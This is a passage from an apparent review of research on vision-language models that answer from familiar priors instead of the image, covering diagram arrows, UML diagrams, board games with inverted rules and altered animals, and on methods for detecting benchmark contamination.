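| Real, things, no knowledge needed | 79.7% | 62.2% | 93.6% | 79.1% |
| Real, things, knowledge needed | 82.6% | 61.8% | 93.1% | 82.3% |
| Real, relations, no knowledge needed | 60.0% | 52.0% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Real, relations, knowledge needed | 68.7% | 54.5% | 84.1% | 72.9% |

The models read the names well but often failed to follow the arrows. Changing the arrows' thickness, color and head size made almost no difference, and neither did telling GPT-4o not to use prior knowledge.

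### The case for background knowledge

Hou and colleagues were surprised that models recognized relations better in real diagrams (68.7%) than in much simpler synthetic ones (58.9%). They concluded that the models identify the things in a diagram and then recall how those things usually relate. This comparison is weak because the pictures, subjects and questions all differ between the two sets. When the questions about real diagrams needed no knowledge, accuracy was 60.0%, about the same as on the synthetic diagrams, so the real diagrams were no easier in themselves.

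A better comparison uses only synthetic diagrams. The researchers drew new ones in the same style, but with arrows only between things whose names have related meanings according to a standard word-similarity measure. Recognition of relations rose by 12 points, while counting hardly changed. The new diagrams did not reuse the old layouts, so they may have been less crowded, but that should have improved counting too. Related names help a model guess which things are connected much more than how many are, so the results fit the background-knowledge explanation better.

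Each question about a real diagram has two versions that use the same picture. When the question needed subject knowledge, accuracy was 8.7 points higher for recognizing relations and 2.9 points higher for recognizing things. Some of the 8.7 points may come from clearer wording. For example, one question asked GPT-4o what was "connected" to June in a diagram of the Earth's orbit. It chose "summer", but the expected answer was "September", the next label along the arrow. "Summer" is a reasonable answer, and asking for the next stage would have avoided the problem.

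Hou and colleagues also found that as real diagrams grew more crowded, accuracy fell on questions about relations but held steady on questions about the things shown. They count this as further evidence that the models do not understand relations. But it also counts against the claim that the models answer from memory, because an owl's diet is no harder to recall when the diagram shows more animals. The drop suggests that the models were at least partly using the arrows.

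### A food web with the wrong arrows

In a food web, an arrow points from the thing eaten to the thing that eats it. One of the real diagrams shows a great horned owl preying on a shrew. If an evaluator reversed only the arrow between them, the diagram would show the shrew eating the owl.

| Question | Original arrow | Reversed arrow | Answer from biology alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the two eats the other in this diagram? | The owl | The shrew | The owl both times |
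| Does an arrow connect the two? | Yes | Yes | Probably yes both times |

The edit reverses the correct answer to the first question, so a model that relies on knowledge of biology has a pair accuracy of zero. The answer to the second question stays the same, so that question cannot show whether a model relies on that knowledge. A matched control would replace the animals' names with letters and keep the arrow.

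Hou and colleagues tried a rougher version of this with GPT-4o and a food web of sea animals. They removed all the arrows from one copy of the diagram and drew random arrows on another. When asked to identify a predator and count the food chains, the model gave the same answers for both copies as for the original, even though the random arrows had changed the correct number of chains to four.

This example covers only one diagram and one model. The random arrows made two of the options for the predator question correct, and the required answer format gave GPT-4o no natural way to point out that the arrows were missing. The original diagram came from a public 2016 dataset, so GPT-4o could have remembered it instead of using general knowledge of biology.

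### Three shortcuts in Chimera

Chi and colleagues tried to measure separately how much models gain from remembering a picture, recalling facts and exploiting the wording of a question. Their test set, CHIMERA, has 1,500 diagrams from Wikipedia, which they chose because many were probably in models' training data. Gemini 2.0 Flash broke each diagram down into short statements, each linking two things by a relation. It also wrote four questions per diagram, which test whether a model can recognize an element, explain a relation, connect the diagram to the real world and draw a conclusion.

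The researchers estimated each shortcut from a different comparison:

- **Remembering the picture:** They redrew each diagram as a plain network of boxes and labeled links. A model that does better on the original may be remembering it. The average difference was about 2 points.
- **Recalling facts:** They compared the recognition questions with the other three kinds, which they expected to be harder. A model that does better on the harder kinds may be using knowledge from training. They put this effect at about 5 points.
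- **Exploiting the wording:** They asked the recognition questions with a blank image, the test behind the 15% estimate mentioned earlier.

The table gives the first two differences for 14 of the 15 models, in points, calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

| Model | Original minus redrawn diagram | Other questions minus recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | −1.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.4 | 0.7 |
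| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −1.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 3.9 | 11.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 4.1 | 15.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Phi-4 5.6B | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| BLIP-3 4B | 0.0 | 31.3 |

On the blank images, the Qwen models depended heavily on the wording, though larger models generally depended on it a little less than smaller ones. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored lower without the diagram than Qwen2.5-VL-3B. When Llama 3.2 90B had to identify which color stood for the television channel ITV4 in a missing graph, it inferred that the color would be distinctive and correctly picked teal.

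The estimate for remembering pictures is hard to interpret because redrawing changes the layout, colors and style, and may lose information. Four people checked samples of the short statements and judged them incomplete for 14% to 29% of the diagrams. Two of the Qwen models did better on the redrawn versions. The zero for BLIP-3 may be a mistake in the paper, which lists identical scores for both versions on all four kinds of question.

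The estimate for recalling facts compares different questions about the same diagram, and the supposedly harder questions can be easier. For a pie chart of a lake's water sources in 1691, the recognition question asks for the percentage from one source. The next question asks what the size of each segment represents, which anyone familiar with pie charts can answer without looking. The filtering also favored this result, because the researchers discarded a diagram if Gemini could answer its recognition question without the image, but did not apply that rule to the other three questions. Even when models received the short statements as text instead of the picture, they scored about 2 points lower on recognition than on the other three.

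Three weak models (BLIP-3 and the two smaller LLaVA models) account for about two thirds of the average effect. For most of the others, the effect was 3 points or less, so I would not read the figures of 2, 5 and 15 as the shares of a model's score that come from each shortcut. The figures also come from different subtractions, and only the blank-image test keeps the question the same while removing everything the diagram could contribute.

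### Reversing one arrow and nothing else

The cleanest comparison uses software diagrams. In a UML class diagram, a standard drawing for planning programs, each box is a class, or type of thing, and the arrows show how the classes relate. An arrow with a hollow triangle from Dog to Animal means that Dog "inherits from" Animal, so a dog is a kind of animal. In *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026) paired 6,000 such diagrams with copies that keep the names and layout but reverse an arrow. They also made controls that replace the names with initials, such as D and A.

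The prompt explained the notation and told the models to rely only on the image. The models then answered "True", "False" or "Unknown" to questions such as whether Dog inherits from Animal.

| Model | Familiar arrow | Reversed arrow | Three boxes, both arrows reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight open models | 69.1% | 35.6% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 99.5% | 80.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.0% | 88.0% | 65.4% |
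| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 91.1% | 86.1% |

The familiarity gap for the open models, all from 2025, averaged 33.5 points. It stayed between 33 and 34 points when the researchers enlarged the images, so small details are not the main problem. Some of the open models could not read the arrows. InternVL3.5-4B, for example, scored 12.4% on the controls. But the four models that passed the checks on reading names and arrows had almost the same average gap, 32.9 points.

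The most convincing result comes from Qwen3-VL-32B, which read inheritance arrows correctly about 99% of the time when the boxes contained only initials, but about 51% of the time when a reversed arrow contradicted the names. Always answering "True" would have scored about 50% on the initials-only controls, so a bias toward "True" cannot explain the difference. The model could read the arrows, but the familiar names interfered.

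GPT-5.4, from 2026, had no gap on the two-box diagrams. Cheng and colleagues argue that the bias returns when they add a third box, citing a fall in accuracy to 86.1%. But they did not test three-box diagrams with only familiar arrows, so accuracy may have fallen because the extra box makes the diagram harder to read. The same uncertainty applies to Qwen3-VL-32B's much larger fall, from 80.3% to 32.2%.

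### Newer models on crowded diagrams

Reading arrows remains difficult for newer models even when a diagram doesn't contradict what they learned in training. In *Knossos and Ariadne*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every box and arrow in computer-generated diagrams. They scored the lists with F1, which penalizes both missing and invented items. GPT-5.6 scored 96.8% for boxes and Claude Opus 5 97.4%. For arrows, they averaged 81.1% and 70.4% overall, but only 61.9% and 54.7% on food webs. GPT-4o, one of the models that Hou and colleagues tested in 2024, scored 16.8% on the food webs.

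Crowding was the main difficulty. GPT-5.6's arrow score fell from 94.4% on simple diagrams to 76.8% on difficult ones, but on route maps, whether arrows ran one way or both ways made little difference. Training on 18,000 of these diagrams raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average arrow score from 46.1% to 80.0%. Guo and colleagues did not include diagrams with implausible arrows, so their scores do not show whether GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 would follow an arrow from an owl to a shrew.

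## Familiar board games with the winning rule reversed

Reversing an arrow changes the diagram, so a model that gets the new version wrong may have misread it. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, April 2026) introduced VLM-Fix, a benchmark that keeps the picture the same and changes the rule for interpreting it. The model sees the final position of a board game and has to name the winner or loser under either the usual rule or one that makes the usual winner lose. Alam uses the term "semantic fixation" for when a model keeps a default interpretation even though the prompt gives a different one.

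### One position under two rules

The games are Tic-Tac-Toe (on a 3-by-3 board), Reversi (5 by 5), Connect Four (4 by 4) and Dots and Boxes (6 by 6). For each game, Alam generated 300 final positions, with each player winning half of them. In Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four, a complete line wins under the standard rule and loses under the inverse rule. In Reversi and Dots and Boxes, the player with more pieces or boxes wins under the standard rule and loses under the inverse rule. The prompt always states the rule, so the task does not require recall of how to play.

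Suppose that X has filled the top row of a Tic-Tac-Toe board and O has two marks in the middle row. These are the correct answers:

| Rule in the prompt | Who is the winner? | Who is the loser? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: three in a row wins | X | O |
| Inverse: three in a row loses | O | X |

Asking who lost as well as who won helps separate two faults. A model that always applies the usual rule, whatever the prompt states, gets both questions right under the standard rule and both wrong under the inverse rule. A model that always names the player who has the line, whatever the question, gets one right under each rule, so it scores 50% on both and shows no gap. Alam asked the ten open models both questions but asked the four commercial models only who won, so the commercial models' results cannot be used to tell these faults apart.

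### Results by game

The table shows the average accuracy of 14 models from 2025 or early 2026, which had to answer immediately. Guessing would score 50%.

| Game | Standard rule | Inverse rule | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 65.7% | 55.5% | 10.2 |
| Reversi | 71.9% | 51.8% | 20.1 |
| Connect Four | 57.3% | 52.9% | 4.4 |
| Dots and Boxes | 73.8% | 50.0% | 23.8 |
| Average | 67.1% | 52.5% | 14.6 |

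The models often misread the boards, since they struggled even with the standard questions. If a model cannot read a position, its accuracy is already low, so reversing the rule cannot lower it much. This may partly explain the small gap in Connect Four.

A score near 50% under the inverse rule could come from guessing, but some models scored well below that. Molmo2-4B, a small open model, scored 71.7% on Dots and Boxes under the standard rule and 22.7% under the inverse rule. It must have read many of the boards correctly and then applied the usual rule. GPT-5.2 had the highest average accuracy under both rules, but its average fell from 88.0% under the standard rule to 76.4% under the inverse rule.

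Thirteen of the 14 models did worse under the inverse rules. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which averaged about 67% on the standard rules and 72% on the inverse ones. Its higher inverse average came from Connect Four, where it scored 53.0% under the standard rule and 86.7% under the inverse rule. Across the other three games, it did about 5 points worse on the inverse rules. In Connect Four, it may have picked the player without a line as the winner too often, which would raise its inverse score and lower its standard one.

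Accuracy also depended on whether the image or the text came first in the prompt. The ten open models averaged 60.2% on the standard rules and 47.0% on the inverse ones when the image came first, compared with 66.2% and 44.8% when the text came first. Putting the rule before the image improved accuracy only on the standard rules, although it might be expected to help a model apply either rule.

### Neutral names for winner and loser

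The inverse rule might be harder in itself, because a model has to find the line and then name the other player. Alam tested this by replacing the words for winning and losing with neutral tags. The model still had to connect a feature of the board with an outcome, but the outcome names no longer suggested which player should get which. Another version used tags with a favorable or unfavorable meaning.

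| Names of the outcomes | Standard rule | Inverse rule | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner and loser | 67.1% | 52.5% | 14.6 |
| Neutral tags | 65.4% | 63.1% | 2.3 |
| Favorable and unfavorable tags | 66.2% | 53.5% | 12.7 |

The gap nearly disappeared with neutral tags, and most of it returned with loaded ones. The usual association between winning and having a line, or having more pieces, explains this much better than the inverse rule being harder to work out. That extra difficulty should have remained with neutral tags.

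On Tic-Tac-Toe under the inverse rule, GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% with the ordinary words, 85.3% with neutral tags and 21.3% with loaded tags. Its accuracy under the standard rule stayed between 86% and 88% in all three conditions, so it could still read the board.

For weaker models, a smaller gap was not always an improvement. On Reversi, neutral tags raised Molmo2-4B's accuracy under the inverse rule from 22.2% to 58.7% but lowered it under the standard rule from 65.1% to 48.5%. Without the familiar words, the model was close to guessing. On the same game, Qwen3-VL-32B gained much more than it lost, rising from 56.9% to 90.9% under the inverse rule and falling from 83.4% to 76.8% under the standard one.

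### Step-by-step reasoning

When the models reasoned before answering, their average accuracy rose to about 85% on the standard rules and 74% on the inverse ones. Open models accounted for almost all of the remaining gap of about 11 points, although one of them, Qwen3-VL-32B, had practically no gap. GPT-5.2 scored at least 99% in every game under both rules, and the two Claude models scored at least 95%. The strongest models tested therefore showed semantic fixation mainly when they answered without reasoning first.

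Reasoning made the fixation worse in some weaker models. On Reversi, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 61.3% under the standard rule and 41.5% under the reversed rule when it answered immediately, but 85.8% and 20.7% when it reasoned first. Reasoning seems to have helped it count the pieces, after which it named the usual winner more reliably. With neutral tags, the same model scored 86.0% under the standard rule and 84.4% under the reversed rule. With loaded tags, it scored 85.6% and 29.4%. I find this the most convincing result in VLM-Fix because only the tags changed and accuracy under the standard rule hardly moved.

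### Training on one rule or both

Alam trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 8,192 questions that used only the standard rules or only the inverse ones. Some versions learned by copying correct answers, and others by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for a correct answer. Both methods improved accuracy on new positions under the rule used in training but lowered it under the opposite rule, though reinforcement learning lowered it less.

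The harm occurred in both directions, so it does not depend on which rule was more familiar beforehand. If the rule never changes during training, a model can answer every question without using the rule in the prompt. Models trained on Tic-Tac-Toe and Reversi with both rules improved on Connect Four and Dots and Boxes, which were not in the training data.

Training with varied leg counts also helped on VLMBias, the set of altered animals, logos and flags described earlier. Alam trained the two Qwen models on simple drawings of birds with one to three legs and other animals with three to five. Before this, neither model had answered correctly for any of VLMBias's altered animals. After training on correct answers, the smaller model scored 34.6% on them and the larger one 21.8%. Gains on other subjects were smaller and less consistent, so the training did not eliminate reliance on familiar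 answers in general.

Another experiment used activation steering, which changes a model's internal states without retraining it. A simple classifier used the states in one of the last 12 layers to predict which rule applied and which answer was correct. The experiment then moved the state at the question toward the average state for the predicted rule and answer. Accuracy improved most on Reversi and Dots and Boxes, and little on Connect Four, where the classifier was less reliable. This suggests that the late layers often hold the information needed to apply the stated rule. But the classifier learned from labeled examples and determined which answer to steer toward, so it did part of the task that the model had failed to do.

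### How much of the effect is visual

VLM-Fix uses the same image under both rules, so its main gap cannot come from one image being more familiar than another. Alam also redrew the boards with different symbols or with a checkerboard texture. In a third version, Alam gave the model the board as text, with no image.

| Form of the board | Standard rule | Inverse rule | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
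| Original image | 67.1% | 52.5% | 14.6 |
| Different symbols | 67.8% | 54.9% | 12.9 |
| Checkerboard texture | 65.9% | 52.9% | 13.0 |
| Text | 69.2% | 58.6% | 10.6 |

Replacing familiar symbols, such as the X and O of Tic-Tac-Toe, did not lower average accuracy under either rule, so a visual substitution does not necessarily make a task harder. But the average hides some losses. On Tic-Tac-Toe, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 82.0% under the standard rule and from 86.0% to 70.7% under the inverse rule. The new symbols may have been less familiar to the model or just harder to tell apart.

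Most of the gap remains when the board is given as text instead of an image. GPT-4.1's average gap was 20.7 points with text and 19.1 with images. GPT-5.2's was 4.4 points with text and 11.6 with images, so the image may still make it harder for some models to apply an unusual rule.

Similar interference occurs in text-only models. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave 11 open language models temporary definitions, such as one in which "doctor" means "forest", then compared the probability of "forest" with that of "hospital", a word that fits the usual meaning of "doctor". In a control prompt, a neutral word such as "class" replaced "doctor". The familiar word reduced the correct answer's advantage in all 11 models, by an average of 1.31 to 2.71 on a logarithmic scale, which means the odds of "forest" over "hospital" were roughly 4 to 15 times lower than with a neutral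 word. The correct answer can still be more likely after this reduction, so accuracy alone would miss some of the interference.

The parallel with VLM-Fix is imperfect. Swapping winner and loser redefines a word as its opposite, and that kind of change had the smallest average effect in Wang's test. *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game whose rules can turn a wall into the player's character, is a closer comparison. *Code over Words* (2026) found that larger language models often did worse than smaller ones when plain English described such rules, but that writing the rules as code reversed the trend.

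The results for altered animals and logos differ from those for the board games. Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, replaced VLMBias images with a sentence that named the object and stated the altered count. Two open models from 2025 then answered at least 98% of the questions correctly. They gave the familiar count 75.9% and 63.6% of the time when they saw the altered image, but only 16.6% and 6.6% of the time with neither an image nor a description. On these questions, the models give the familiar answer mainly because of the picture. However, the sentence contained the answer, which made the task much easier than reading a text board.

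### Flipped images and renamed objects

Alam also tested whether making the images and questions in VLMBias less familiar would help, using two changes that leave the correct answer the same. One turned each image upside down, which changes how the subject looks but keeps all of its parts and the background. The other renamed what the model had to count, so "Count the legs of this animal" became an instruction to count the visible legs and report them as "ITEMs".

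These are the averages for the same 14 models. The familiar-answer rate is the same measure as Vo and colleagues' bias rate.

| Subject | Measure | Unchanged | Flipped | Renamed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Accuracy | 3.6% | 5.7% | 8.5% | 22.2% |
| | Familiar answers | 93.2% | 88.9% | 83.8% | 67.5% |
| Logos | Accuracy | 13.9% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 15.7% |
| | Familiar answers | 71.4% | 60.2% | 65.6% | 56.0% |
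| Flags | Accuracy | 25.9% | 24.2% | 30.6% | 29.0% |
| | Familiar answers | 55.1% | 55.4% | 51.8% | 49.8% |
| Game boards | Accuracy | 11.4% | 13.7% | 14.1% | 16.2% |
| | Familiar answers | 66.6% | 61.1% | 58.0% | 51.1% |
| Overall | Accuracy | 11.6% | 13.3% | 15.0% | 20.7% |
| | Familiar answers | 76.7% | 70.9% | 69.5% | 58.9% |

On the animals, flipping the picture alone added 2.1 points to accuracy and renaming alone added 4.9, but doing both added 18.6. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 4.6% to 39.9% with both changes. Perhaps either the picture or the word "animal" is often enough to prompt the familiar answer, so removing one cue has little effect while the other remains.

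An upside-down animal should be no easier to see than an upright one, so better vision probably doesn't explain the gain. Flipping is therefore a cleaner test than removing the background, which also removes clutter. The new wording is a less clean test because it adds the word "visible", which may itself lead a model to rely more on the image, although Vo and colleagues found that telling models to answer only from the image helped very little.

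The familiar-answer rate fell by 17.8 points overall, while accuracy rose by only 9.1, so other wrong answers replaced about half of the lost familiar answers. In an extreme case, InternVL3.5-4B's familiar-answer rate on the animals fell from 98.4% to 22.0%, but its accuracy reached only 15.0%. On logos, familiar answers became much less common, but average accuracy barely changed. The figures cover only altered images, so they do not show whether the changes made models miscount ordinary animals.

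Wang and colleagues weakened the visual cue more directly by identifying visual tokens whose internal states corresponded to the animal's name, such as "peacock", and blocking the model from using them while it answered. On a mixture of normal and altered animals, Gemma-4-31B's counting accuracy rose from 40.9% to 58.8%, and Qwen3-VL-32B's rose by 14.2 points. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped less, so the gain did not come only from giving the model less of the image to process.

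## Benchmark images seen during training

The images and answers of older benchmarks have been public for years, and some have ended up in training data, which can also raise a model's score. The pictures of five-legged dogs in VLMBias were new when Vo and colleagues tested models on them, so no model could have memorized the answers.

Several open training sets contain images from public benchmarks. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar et al., 2025) compared three widely used training sets with the images in 66 public benchmarks and found that between 2.15% and 3.05% of the training images also appeared in a benchmark. Removing those images before retraining a small model on each set lowered its average score by 2.7 to 3.7 points. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found similar rates for identical images, usually below 3%, and up to 7% for nearly identical ones. The overlap can be much larger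 for a single benchmark. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists 3,056 samples in one open training collection that duplicate material from MMStar, a benchmark with only 1,500 questions.

Outsiders cannot search private training data in this way. They need a test that works from a model's answers alone.

### Training models on the test

A contamination test is hard to check without knowing which models are contaminated, so Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, deliberately trained models on benchmark questions. They used two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) and Qwen2-VL-7B (2024), and two multiple-choice benchmarks whose questions require the image, MMStar and RealWorldQA.

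The researchers trained each model on the test questions for one, two or three epochs, or complete passes. Some versions used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. Others used standard fine-tuning, which changes the original parameters. The researchers adjusted the learning rate to make sure the training inflated the scores.

They then altered the test images. One RealWorldQA question asks for the speed limit on a road and offers 25, 35 and 45. The sign in the photograph shows 35. The method has four steps:

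1. Pick a different option at random as the new correct answer, in this case 45.
2. Give GPT-4o the question, the old answer and the new one, and have it write a detailed description of the scene that would make the new answer correct.
3. Have the image generator Flux draw that scene. An add-on called ControlNet makes it follow outlines traced from the original photograph, so the road and the sign stay where they were.
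4. Discard the new image if the question no longer has one clear answer.

The question and options stay the same, but the edit to the image changes the correct answer from 35 to 45. A model that reads the sign should answer 45, while one that has memorized the item is likely to answer 35. Park and colleagues flag a model as contaminated if its accuracy is lower on the altered images than on the originals. This test doesn't require the training data or an uncontaminated copy of the model.

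### Results on MMStar

| Model and training on the test | Originals | Altered images | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 62.02% | 78.18% | +16.16 |
| LoRA, 1 epoch | 78.38% | 71.31% | −7.07 |
| LoRA, 3 epochs | 95.96% | 63.64% | −32.32 |
| Standard, 3 epochs | 98.99% | 55.96% | −43.03 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 37.78% | 69.29% | +31.51 |
| LoRA, 1 epoch | 52.53% | 44.24% | −8.29 |
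| LoRA, 3 epochs | 54.34% | 38.18% | −16.16 |
| Standard, 3 epochs | 50.71% | 36.97% | −13.74 |

Both clean models did better on the altered images, and every contaminated version did worse. The drop generally grew with the number of epochs.

It is somewhat unclear what the contaminated Qwen models trained on, because the paper's appendix gives the same figures for models trained on a mixture of six benchmarks. For three epochs of LoRA on MMStar alone, it gives 91.52% on the original images and 67.47% on the altered ones. That drop is 24 points instead of 32, which is still large.

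Even the heavily contaminated models did not answer only from memory. Altering an image always changes the correct answer, so a model that just repeated memorized answers would score close to zero on the altered images. After three epochs of LoRA fine-tuning, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 95.96% on the original images and 63.64% on the altered ones, so it got both versions right in at least 59.6% of pairs.

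The result for LLaVA-1.5-7B is less clear. Three epochs of LoRA raised its accuracy on the original images by 17 points but lowered its accuracy on the altered images by 31. Memorized answers could explain the drop, but so could general damage from repeated training on a small set of questions. Training a model for as long on unrelated questions would help separate the two explanations, as would counting how often the contaminated models gave the original answer, as Vo and colleagues did with familiar answers.

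An experiment with real photographs avoids the problem that the altered images were easier. NaturalBench pairs photographs of similar scenes that differ in a way that changes the answer. Clean LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 65.63% on one half of the pairs and 65.89% on the other. After three epochs of LoRA fine-tuning on the first half, it scored 91.11% on that half and 57.32% on the other. The two halves were about equally hard for the clean model, so the 34-point gap must come from the training.

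### Shuffled options, missing images and other checks

Park and colleagues ran three existing checks on the same models. The table shows how many of the six contaminated versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B each check detected.

| Check | MMStar | RealWorldQA | Needs a clean copy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | 6 | 6 | No |
| Rotated options | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| No image | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Easier wrong options | 0 | 5 | No |

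The three older checks did nearly as well on RealWorldQA, so the advantage of altered images depends partly on the benchmark. Two of them also need a clean copy for comparison, which outsiders rarely have.

In the rotation check, the model answers each question several times with the options in a different order, and the question counts as correct only if every answer is right. A contaminated model should lose more accuracy under this rule than a clean one. But after three epochs of LoRA fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 55.56% on MMStar with rotation and 54.34% without. A stricter rule should not raise a score, so the two runs probably differed in some other way.

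Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, shuffle the options only once, moving the correct answer to a new position. They also deliberately trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,340 test questions from the ScienceQA benchmark. Its accuracy rose from 61.4% to about 70%, and shuffling then lowered it by only 2.1 to 3.4 points. Most of the gain survived because a model can remember the answer itself as well as its position. A model that remembers the answer "35" can still choose it after it moves from B to C. Altering the image is a more sensitive check for this kind of memory because it makes "35" wrong.

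When Song and colleagues shuffled the options in MMStar for 12 models from 2023 and 2024, nine did slightly better and none lost more than 1.2 points. The researchers also count the questions a model gets right before shuffling and wrong afterward, as a sign that individual items have leaked. But a model that guesses at random on four-option questions also goes from right to wrong 18.75% of the time (0.25 × 0.75). Fuyu-8B had the highest rate on MMStar, 17.7%, and its accuracy was only 28.2%.

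The check without images tests whether accuracy has risen on questions that should require the picture. It did not detect three epochs of standard training on MMStar in LLaVA-1.5-7B. After that training, the model's accuracy rose with images but fell from 19.39% to 8.69% without them. The model may have learned to connect each answer with the picture and the question together, so that neither was enough alone.

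Song and colleagues similarly checked whether contamination came from the language models inside vision-language models. They gave six of these language models the MMStar questions without images and instructed them to indicate when they could not answer. Accuracy ranged from 3.4% to 25.6%. The researchers attribute the correct answers to benchmark text in the training data, but some questions may be answerable from general knowledge, and guessing would score about 25%.

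In the last check, the wrong options are correct answers to unrelated questions, which makes them easy to rule out. A model counts as contaminated if it does worse on this easier version. All six contaminated versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B did better on the easier version of MMStar, so the check missed them. It flagged Qwen2-VL-7B after three epochs of standard training, but the model's accuracy fell only from 98.99% to 97.78% and had almost no room to rise.

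Detectors can also give false positives. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) used two detectors that flag questions whose answers are unusually predictable to a model. Both seemed to find contamination in medical benchmarks, but they gave much the same signal for BLIP-2, an older general model that is very unlikely to have trained on those questions.

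### Contaminated models that pass

The altered images were much easier for clean models than the originals, at least on MMStar. GPT-4o's description emphasizes the details that determine the answer, so a small, barely legible sign in the original can become a large, clear one. The filter also removes unclear altered images without requiring the originals to be equally clear.

This makes false alarms less likely but lets light contamination go unnoticed. Suppose training on the test set raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the original MMStar images from 62% to 72% and left its accuracy on the altered images at 78%. Its score on the originals would be inflated by 10 points, but the model would pass because it still did 6 points better on the altered images.

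Comparing its gain with a clean model's would reveal the problem, but there is no standard gain for clean models. Park and colleagues tested four other models on RealWorldQA, assuming they were clean. The gains ranged from 0.72 points for InternVL-2.5-8B to 16.18 for Phi-3.5-Vision. InternVL-2.5-8B's small gain could be normal, or contamination could have reduced it.

The method missed some contaminated models when the task was to describe an image freely. Clean LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 72.20% on the original images and 76.87% on the altered ones. After one epoch of standard training on the originals, three versions scored 87.72% on them and 88% to 89% on the altered images, so none showed a drop. The altered images were not in the training data, yet accuracy on them rose by at least 11 points. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning what sort of description scores well rather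 than from remembering particular images.

Park and colleagues' models also trained on the test questions at the end, when memory of them should be strongest. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that language models can lose the benefit of seeing a test question even 12 times if they train on enough new text afterward. To imitate earlier exposure, Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into 665,000 other training samples and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on them once. The model scored 51.82% on the original images, no better than the clean version's 52.05%, and 50.00% on the altered ones. The method flagged this model, but the drop from original to altered images was eight questions out of 440 and could be chance.

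A model can also train on test items without memorizing them. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) describes small language models that were trained on a mathematics test with LoRA but still varied their answers when asked the same question repeatedly. A detector that looks for repetitive answers did no better than chance, but simpler checks of how predictable the test text was to the models worked.

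The filter is another weakness, since it kept only 440 of RealWorldQA's 765 items and about a third of MMStar's 1,500. (Park and colleagues give both 478 and 495 for MMStar, and their percentages fit 495.) The MMStar originals it kept were somewhat easier for clean LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored 37.78% on them and 32.87% on the full set. The kept items may also underrepresent questions about text and complicated shapes, which the image generator draws badly.

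When OpenAI's o3 did the filtering instead of people, it kept 294 RealWorldQA items, 253 of which people had also kept. The method still flagged every contaminated model, but some margins were much smaller. For Qwen2-VL-7B after three epochs of LoRA, the drop was 5.44 points, compared with 27.27 on the items people selected.

Developers now use similar checks on their own models. *Section 6*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 83.2% on the original questions in CharXiv, a benchmark about charts, and 85.1% on new variants. According to the summary, this suggests that memorization had little effect. That is a reasonable reading, and the scores rule out a large effect if the variants were as hard as the originals. If the variants were easier, memorization could still have somewhat inflated the original score.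 For another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, Anthropic found many of the images in its training data and left the results out. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, another part of the summary, equally difficult variants were too hard to make.

### One test item and a kind of thing

A model that has memorized the speed-limit item connects one photograph and question with the answer 35, which helps it only with the original version. Familiarity with speed-limit signs in general comes from seeing thousands of them with different numbers. That experience should help the model read 45 as well as 35, so it raises accuracy on both versions and largely cancels out when an evaluator compares them.

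With the altered animals, there is no item to remember, only a usual number of legs.

| Test | Answer from memory of the item | Answer from familiarity with the kind of thing |
|---|---|---|
| A known photograph, with the sign changed from 35 to 45 | 35 | None, because both limits are common |
| A new picture of a dog with five legs | None | 4 |

Park and colleagues' method therefore detects contamination more directly than it detects reliance on familiar kinds of things. A model can pass it and still rely on the usual answer. GPT-4o scored 4.25 points higher on the altered RealWorldQA images than on the originals, but Ullman found that it mistook most altered illusions for genuine ones. The method doesn't fully separate the two problems, because the new answer is random and some of the altered scenes may be unusual. A lower score on those scenes could come from contamination or from reliance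 on familiar kinds of things.

Searching the training data can also fail to distinguish copies of test images from images that are merely similar. Xu and colleagues compared SLAKE, a benchmark of medical scans, with 1.85 million figures from medical articles. Depending on the image encoder, 4.2% or 19.8% of the SLAKE images had an extremely close match. The researchers inspected 20 images flagged under a strict criterion. The matches were the same type of scan from the same angle, but of different patients, with at most one possible exception.

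*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) counts a training sample as leaked only if both its image and its text closely match a test item, so a test photograph paired with a different question stays in the training data. This rule is sensible for preventing memorized answers, but a benchmark that meets it can still contain images the model has seen.

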